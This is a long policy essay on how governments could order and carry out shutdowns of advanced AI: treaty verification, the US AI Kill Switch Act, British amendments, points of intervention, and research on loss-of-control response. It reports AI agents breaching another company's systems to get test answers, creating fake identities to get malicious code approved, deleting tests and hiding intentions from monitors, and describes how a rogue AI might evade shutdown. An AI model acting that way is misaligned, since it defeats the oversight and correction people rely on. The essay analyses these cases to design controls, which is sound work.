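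The threats also lack a clear trigger. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI research speeds up gradually, so a government could not easily tell when a rival had gone too far. It might strike too late, or attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Still, the risk of sabotage could make a treaty more attractive, because governments might accept inspectors as a safer way to learn what their rivals are doing.

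### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without

The nuclear treaty that Hunt cites as a precedent appears to be the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side watched the other destroy its missiles, inspected the other's sites at short notice, and stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

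The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The treaty had worked well while inspections continued, which suggests that an agreement to halt AI development would need inspections for as long as the halt lasted.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist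 in the programme, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

Like missile factories, chip factories and the largest data centres are few, large and hard to move. Small clusters of chips and research into cheaper training pose the same problem as biological laboratories, where the same equipment serves legal and illegal purposes. An AI treaty might therefore be fairly easy to verify in its first years but become harder to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention, as training got cheaper. Pasechnik's defection suggests that protecting whistleblowers would matter more as verification got harder.

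### The diplomacy of late 2026

None of the main international initiatives of late 2026 limits what anyone may train or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. The closest to Barnett and Scher's proposal is a call that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It asks UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI reaches certain levels of capability. The call is not binding, and it does not create the body or set those levels, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI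 Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The United States and China made a smaller promise that same week, after Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. They agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

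The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook this for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The countries would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. McGuire thought the relationship might not allow much more than the September results.

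Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

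The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron presented on 9 November, contains companies' most specific promises. Developers promise to disclose their models' known capabilities and risks, give qualified independent experts access, and set up ways to interrupt their systems. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Both will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

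These promises are voluntary. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that there are no penalties or binding deadlines, and that no international authority can order a suspension. The first signatories were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron wants to make the declaration's principles a condition of market access, which would give companies a commercial reason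 to comply.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that lack the means to implement them. That help would matter because low-income countries have six computer security incident response teams, compared with 500 in rich countries, according to HeadTopics. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The appeal doesn't bind any government, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

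Andy Burnham wants members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign his proposed Manchester Compact at their November 2027 summit, when Britain will lead the group. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better place than Paris to seek a worldwide agreement. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he disliked, and its declarations are not legally binding.

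Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act. If Epoch's growth estimate holds, by then companies will be selling about two and a half times as much AI computing power each quarter as they do now.

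## How a government could be given power to order a shutdown

Until governments agree on international rules, each can act only against companies within its jurisdiction, and only if some law allows it. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from rivals. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the models. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

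Officials can send such a letter without consulting the public, and the company has little chance to contest it because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

But the letter restricted only foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). American users lost the models only because Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks for users. If companies build such checks, they could comply with the next export order and still leave a dangerous model running for every American customer.

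Congressman Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to replace this workaround with a power designed for the purpose.

### California's vetoed bill

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed a bill requiring an off switch. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a full shutdown. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's training run.

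The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models. Publishers of open-weight models objected that they could not stop copies on other people's machines, so Wiener limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. The bill gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown. The state's attorney general would have had to sue and ask a court to intervene.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it judged models by their size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. California's next attempt, SB 53, kept some of the publishing and reporting duties but dropped the shutdown requirement.

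### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Newsom's objection also applies to the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which uses the same $100 million figure. The bill covers any AI system whose training used computing power that would cost more than that at market cloud prices. If a leading 2023 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times the threshold in Bernie Sanders's bill. As chips get cheaper, developers can use more operations without crossing the dollar threshold, and they are also learning to get more from each operation.

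A company must also meet three conditions. It has to operate such a system, offer it to others through an API or a similar service, and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Together, these conditions exempt universities, hobbyists and start-ups.

If "such technology" means a particular model, the revenue condition would exclude newly released models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 days before the June order, so the model had earned nothing in 2025 and would not have counted until 2027 at the earliest. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models, which would cover OpenAI and Anthropic immediately, but they should make that explicit. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also fix the problem, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

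Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup. These measures would let officials respond to, for example, a model that is unusually good at hacking without taking it away from people who use it to translate letters. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

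The government could order a company to use these capabilities only after a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four things happening outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from the software that monitors it or would shut it down.
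- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires harm. The fourth is especially broad, because AI agents often misunderstand what people want. An agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and deletes the tests, has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so a shutdown over something this small would be hard to defend. Officials could still use the incident to justify a milder order.

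### An order from start to finish

Suppose the Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders a company to shut down a model. The company must preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then check, inspecting the site if necessary. Keeping the weights lets the company restart the model if the alarm was false.

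The company has until noon on 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the Secretary has until 8 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order, until 30 April, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, but it sets no deadline for the court. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's decision during review. Unless the court suspends the order or the Secretary answers early, a mistaken order would last at least a week.

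The bill does not say when an order ends or what the company must do to get permission to restart. A company that misses the deadline for going to court could therefore remain under the order until the Secretary decides to lift it.

If the company ignores the order, the Secretary can fine it up to $20 million a day after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. At the maximum fine, the smallest company covered by the bill would owe a full year of its AI revenue after 25 days. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, and managers who defied the court would risk punishment for contempt.

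Failing to build the switch would cost a company up to $2 million a day. However, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within that time. Regular drills would reveal many such defects before an emergency, but the bill does not require them.

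### How the Act fits the events of June and July

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to both the June order and the Hugging Face breach. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and it fits neither case well.

The July breach began during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill's exclusion for structured testing applied. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of such testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the models left when they got into another company's systems. The officials' argument is probably stronger, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to ask a court to decide what it means.

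In June the government was worried about what people could get Anthropic's models to do. The bill would not let it act on that worry, because it could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. Some of the bill's supporters seem to have missed this. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on the capabilities companies should have, not in the one on when the government may order their use.

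If a laboratory test showed that a model already on sale could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until somebody used it before acting. Even then, it might not count as a covered incident until ten people had died. Excluding tests makes sense because companies would look less hard for dangerous behaviour if they could lose a product over any alarming result. But Congress could keep most of that exclusion and still let officials act if a model reached real computers during a test, or if a judge agreed that a test had revealed a grave danger to the public.

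The Medicare breach fits better in one respect, because the agent was doing ordinary research. But the definition of loss of control depends on the system's goal, and this agent was apparently pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, using methods nobody had approved. Officials would have to argue that the agent had altered its safety restrictions or disobeyed instructions in a "high-stakes context". Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, so late detection would still delay the report.

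The Act would not cover a laboratory that used its most advanced models only for its own research and sold nothing, however dangerous its work. A company that publishes a model's weights for others to run might earn too little to be covered, but a cloud company that made $500 million from hosting the same model would be covered. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American operation, supports the bill but says more work is needed on superintelligence. In September, TechRadar described the bill as at a very early stage. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

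### The British amendments

In Britain, Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power in May 2026, two months before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with him on the proposal, and eleven MPs from several parties signed in support.

The amendment in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have let ministers create the power later through regulations, rather than giving it to them directly. They could then have ordered a data centre, or an AI system it ran, to shut down if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

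Sobel's condition is both stricter and more flexible than the American one. A minor malfunction would not be enough, but ministers could act before anyone died if a break-in seemed likely to lead to something much worse.

The regulations would have had to require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before they could reopen. Ministers would have had seven days to explain an order to Parliament and would then have had to try to arrange a debate. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

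The amendment requires ministers to give an operator notice only after they have taken enforcement action, such as closing premises because the operator has broken the rules. The High Court could then cancel the action or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original order would have no special right of appeal and would have to use judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* described stronger protection, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

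The amendment probably wouldn't help if somebody were developing superintelligence on British soil, at least until the system had done some damage. Andrea Miotti said that it would, in a post on X that Computer Weekly also quoted. But an emergency exists only if an AI system available to essential services, or to a substantial number of people in Britain, has already compromised a computer system. A company training a model in secret would meet neither condition.

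MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June, along with many other amendments, but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, all on other proposals, and the bill went to the Lords without a shutdown power.

By late August, Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a revised version there, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). His version covered companies that provide AI on a large scale as well as data centre operators, so it appeared to include foreign companies with many British users, although ministers would have struggled to enforce an order abroad. It also allowed ministers to close a data centre if a private system running there had caused the emergency. Anyone who broke the rules could go to prison for up to two years, whereas Sobel's version created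 an offence but set no penalty.

The extra subsection on prison terms changed the amendment's numbering, but the cross-references kept the old numbers. The duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court therefore referred to the list of penalties instead of the minister's powers. Parliamentary drafters could have fixed the error in minutes, but uncorrected, it would have weakened the amendment's main protection against misuse.

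Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute set safety standards for frontier models and suspend a model that failed them. The institute could have acted before any incident, when a model's abilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services. Of the British and American proposals, this one came closest to covering a case like Anthropic's in June.

The Lords committee had moved past the shutdown amendment by 4 September, when its next list of proposals began at a later clause. A week later, the government announced that it opposed the amendment. This type of committee does not hold votes, so an amendment the government opposes cannot pass there, though its author can bring it back at a later stage.

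Yet the government was seeking a similar power. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by a minister, Baroness Lloyd, to let the government order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable them, wherever in the world the supplier is. Ministers would need only to consider that a national security risk "arises or could arise", and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The clause does not mention AI, but it seems to cover AI services.

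Such an order could make hospitals and power companies stop using an American model, for example, while leaving it running for everyone else. Ministers could therefore limit some of the damage from a model they could not shut down. This power would not let them stop an agent attacking Britain from a data centre in Texas.

### False alarms

Officials will often have to decide whether to shut down a model before they know what it did. The American bill makes this harder by counting hiding an "intention" as an incident. Investigators can establish that a model deleted a log, but researchers disagree about what it would mean for a model to have an intention.

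Graduated measures are the best protection against a mistaken shutdown, because officials who are unsure can slow a model or suspend a few accounts while they investigate. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court order compensation, which would give ministers another reason to check their evidence but could also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

Neither the American bill nor the British amendments set an expiry date for shutdown orders. Legislators could let officials act at once but have the order expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. Officials would then have to produce evidence quickly, and the company would not need to win a lawsuit to get its model back.

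### Political abuse

A president could also use a shutdown power to punish a company he dislikes or to help a competitor. The American bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but the president appoints all three. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that a pretext would be easy to find, and the Secretary could rewrite the rules on which companies are covered.

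The bill would require companies to have the means to cut off an individual user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, officials could order companies to do so. This would help against a hacker, but a government could also use it against a journalist or a political opponent, who might not find out who had made the decision. The bill gives the company, but not the user, a right to appeal against such an order.

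Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The American bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Under Lloyd's proposal, ministers could forbid a company to reveal that it had received an order. A minister told MPs in February that Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted national security orders. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the government then wrote that it would give Parliament copies by default, with exceptions for national security.

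The strongest safeguard is to require a judge's approval first, as Anthropic's draft bill does. This takes time, but courts already handle urgent search warrant requests at night and at weekends. A law could let officials act alone when there is no time to ask first, provided they went to a judge within a day or two. Clement-Jones wanted the power to be "democratically accountable", and the seven-day report to Parliament makes it more so than a confidential letter to a committee would.

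### Hijacking the switch

Equipment that can turn off an important service is an attractive target for criminals and hostile states. They might break into the equipment or send a convincing fake order, perhaps during a military crisis or another attack.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a Commons debate in which the MP who chairs Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. He warned that somebody could have used them to disable entire public transport networks. The buyers had not known about those switches, but every attacker would know from a shutdown law that AI systems had them.

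The American bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company. The government sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, so a hacker who broke into a government network could not turn off a model directly. The British amendments would let ministers authorise someone to turn off an operator's systems directly if the operator seemed about to break the rules. That would help against an operator who refused to cooperate, but doing it remotely would give hackers another way in.

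Sobel and Clement-Jones both required secure communication channels. A company could also confirm each order through a second channel and require two employees to approve the shutdown. Drills would show how long these checks take and whether staff could recognise a fake order.

### Switches in foreign hands

Another country's shutdown order has already affected Britain. Four days after the June order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited it as a reason to worry about decisions based on "the narrow interests of a foreign, commercial or state actor". She also noted that two American companies, Amazon and Microsoft, hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. The same day, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology.

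The AI Kill Switch Act would make the American shutdown power more predictable for other countries, because officials would have to show that an incident had occurred. But a shutdown would affect users worldwide. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting "critical infrastructure" when setting the rules for companies, but the Act does not require the Secretary to count infrastructure abroad. Companies would have to notify their users as far as practicable, but nobody would have to warn foreign governments.

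A shutdown in Britain could also affect neighbouring countries. Sobel told MPs that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, so closing a data centre there could interrupt services in Dublin or Paris.

Allies could agree to warn each other before a shutdown and to exempt one another's hospitals and power companies where this was safe. This agreement would be most useful in false alarms and trade disputes. If a model were out of control, exempting foreign hospitals would leave copies of it running, so the government ordering the shutdown would have good reason not to exempt them.

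## What can be switched off and what cannot

What people can do to carry out a government's shutdown order depends on where the AI is running and who controls the machines. Thierry Poibeau, a French AI researcher, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that the image of a single off button is misleading, because no one person controls AI as a whole. But he thought people could shut down a specific system if they controlled the machines and services it depends on, according to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

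### From one account to the power supply

The narrowest option is to suspend a customer's account. The company that runs the model can do this in seconds, and only that customer loses service. This works well against one careless or malicious customer, though they may open another account or go to a competitor.

The company can also stop a model's inference for everyone, as Anthropic did within hours in June. An organisation that uses agents can stop its own without affecting anyone else's. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, paused its riskiest tests after its agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, an incident it reported in August. It also tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced on 1 October that it could resume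 most of its testing. Pausing the tests took one decision, but several teams had to work on the changes before they could restart.

A data centre's operator can turn off the machines, but a large model usually runs at several sites. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that data centres have backup systems to save work during an outage. Software built to survive the loss of one site may automatically restart the model at another, so operators would have to shut down every site at once or disable the automatic restart first.

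Cutting a data centre's network connections leaves an AI model there running but unable to reach users or attack computers outside. Investigators can then examine the machines with their memory intact, which they could not do after a power cut. The site's other customers also lose their connections. A large site may have several network connections, supplied by different companies, and all of them would have to be cut.

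Cutting the electricity may be one of the slowest ways to switch off an advanced AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully do it quickly, and that a court order would be a more realistic route. Even with clear authority, officials would have to deal with backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would therefore need the operator's help or their own people on site, and in either case they could turn off the machines directly.

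Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They complain that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it.

The times below are rough estimates for operators who cooperate and know which machines to stop.

| Point of intervention | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | What else stops |
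|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company running the model | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work with the model |
| Inference | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | All other uses of the model |
| Data centre | The site's operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' work on the same machines |
| Network | The site's operator and network companies | Minutes to hours | Other traffic on the same connections |
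| Power supply | The site's operator and the electricity company | Hours to days if there is backup power | Everything at the site, and possibly nearby homes and businesses |

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions and businesses build AI into more of their work. The machines will still turn off, but a growing number of legitimate services will stop with them.

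### Four cases

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra whom AFP also quoted, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. At one level, the system is centralised and entirely under its operator's control, and he considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible". At the other two, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files or machines, and stopping everything would be much harder.

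A model is usually easiest to switch off when one company hosts it domestically, because the government can reach the company, the data centres and the network. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI that is confined to data centres. The June order was issued under these conditions, but it would have been harder to carry out if Anthropic had refused or if somebody had already copied the weights.

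If the model runs abroad, a government can block its use at home, which would help if a medical model started recommending dangerous doses. But the model's agents could still attack the country's computers. Their traffic might come from the same cloud data centres that host local shops' websites and hospitals' records, so blocking all of it would do a lot of damage. Officials would usually do better to call the foreign company or its government, though the result would depend on how quickly someone there agreed to act.

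Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, each person or organisation running a copy can stop only that copy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But to answer quickly, it needs its weights in the chips' memory, and a leading 2023 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. Most people who want to run a model that large have to rent the chips, and cloud companies could cut them off if they knew which customers were running it.

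Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop. A government could ask everyone to delete a dangerous one, and most businesses would probably comply, but officials would have no way to check private computers. Barnett and colleagues think it might not be technically feasible to shut down an AI that is spread widely across personal computers.

The fourth case is an agent with permissions in many organisations' systems. Suppose 500 companies use the same agent to pay their invoices. If it relies on one developer's model, the developer can stop it everywhere within minutes. But each company has given the agent access to its email, accounts and bank, and that access stays valid after the model stops, until the company cancels it. If the agent has misused its access, each company also has to find out what the agent changed.

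A harmful program would be harder to stop if it had spread to computers beyond the agent's original environment. Papernot gave AFP the example of a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. People would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device". If they missed one, it could spread again.

### What continues after the model stops

An agent acts through other programs and people, and its actions can have effects long after it stops. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that during the AI Security Institute's test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI created fake identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade real people to approve malicious code. If somebody had approved the code, it could have kept running on other people's computers after the institute ended the test. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse a payment it has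 made or make people forget a false message.

Other automated systems can also keep a problem going. If an AI trading program sells a large number of shares, the fall in price may cause other programs to sell, and turning off the first one won't stop them. Barnett and colleagues therefore want stock markets, power grids and supply chains to have their own fail-safes. A stock exchange can suspend trading without knowing which program started the fall.

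*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the failure that starts a disaster and the way it spreads as separate steps, each needing its own explanation. This distinction is useful in an emergency because even after an engineer confirms that a model is off by checking the machines it ran on, somebody still has to check whether the harm has stopped spreading.

Delay makes all of this harder, because an agent active for weeks has had more time to change things. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from its testing of new models that detection is getting harder too.

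### Circuit breakers and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University in Kansas, proposes a plan for responding to AI that is already out of control. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other researchers define it more broadly. He plans responses only for the costly cases, since nothing would work in the impossible ones. He also wants precautions that would keep recovery possible, such as power stations with physical off switches that hackers cannot reach, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation.

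He divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no AI is trying to defeat its operators. For example, several systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, and disconnecting them from each other would end the problem. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do to stop it.

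For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. A circuit breaker for AI might disconnect a group of agents that started using far more computing power than expected. If the breaker failed, it should leave them disconnected.

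In an adversarial case, officials would escalate deliberately, starting with a narrow measure and moving to broader ones if it failed, with approval from a higher level of government each time. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while preparing for escalation would need approval from national security officials.

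He also sorts incidents into three classes by how severe a response they justify:

- Class 0 needs only local measures, up to closing a single data centre.
- Class 1 justifies restricting important infrastructure, for instance by closing groups of data centres, cutting networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 justifies an emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power and factories. This would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when people were about to lose control of their future.

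He generally opposes automatic breakers for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He also expects a large jump between the first two classes, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three.

Gruetzemacher suggests using the stronger measures once an incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. This would prevent overreaction, but it could make officials wait too long. Suppose closing a group of data centres would cost £1 billion, and an incident's total damage doubles every day. If officials give the order when damage reaches £1 billion and need three days to carry it out, it will have grown to £8 billion by the time the centres close. They would do better to compare the cost of acting with the harm they expect if they wait, although expected harm is harder to estimate.

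The plan also requires officials to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves the problem of detection to others. The agents in the Hugging Face breach broke into another company's systems on purpose, but apparently to get the answers to a test, so they don't fit either category well. The breach's severity was Class 0 at most.

Circuit breakers would also do little to prevent one of his own examples of accidental loss of control, in which people slowly become so dependent on AI that they can no longer agree to turn it off. The change would be too gradual to trigger a breaker.

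Once officials have stopped an AI, they must remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher calls the first step containment and the second neutralisation. If officials reconnect a data centre while a dangerous program is still on its machines, they will have to contain it again. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. But the longer the checks take, the more harm the shutdown itself does, so officials will be under pressure to reconnect too early.

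A country would need help from other governments to manage a major incident spread across borders, unless it was prepared to violate their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this but does not work out how governments would cooperate.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimistic conclusions apply only to the most extreme emergencies.

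The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much modern equipment would fail, and buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps especially large data centres.

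The pulse could also destroy the power grids that people need to survive and to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead.

Another option is to shut down the global internet, but it has few central points of control. One way would be to disrupt the routing system that directs traffic between networks, but the US government would have to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, as well as hundreds of undersea cables, private links and satellites.

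Vermeer thinks it might be easier to disable the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day before failing. The system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might manage without it.

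He concludes that an internet shutdown might slow an AI's spread but would not remove the AI, and that the shutdown would probably never be complete. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services and armed forces, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The last option is to build specialised AI to fight the dangerous one. Vermeer describes one type that would spread through computers and use up the processing power the dangerous AI needs, and another that would hunt it down and delete it. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. The defensive AI could have whole data centres, while the dangerous one would have to take computing power wherever it could. But a defensive AI with enough freedom to win might itself escape human control, and restrictions that prevented this might make it too weak.

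Gruetzemacher would save such programs for neutralisation, because they would not immediately cut off the computers and power the dangerous AI depends on. Vermeer thinks governments could combine several methods, but he doubts this would be enough. He puts more hope in preventing such a crisis and in agreeing plans with other countries beforehand, so that each could quickly carry out local shutdowns.

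### RAND's crisis exercise

In 2025 RAND also asked current and former US officials, along with analysts, to act out a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 participants in all, 17 of whom had worked in government. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response.

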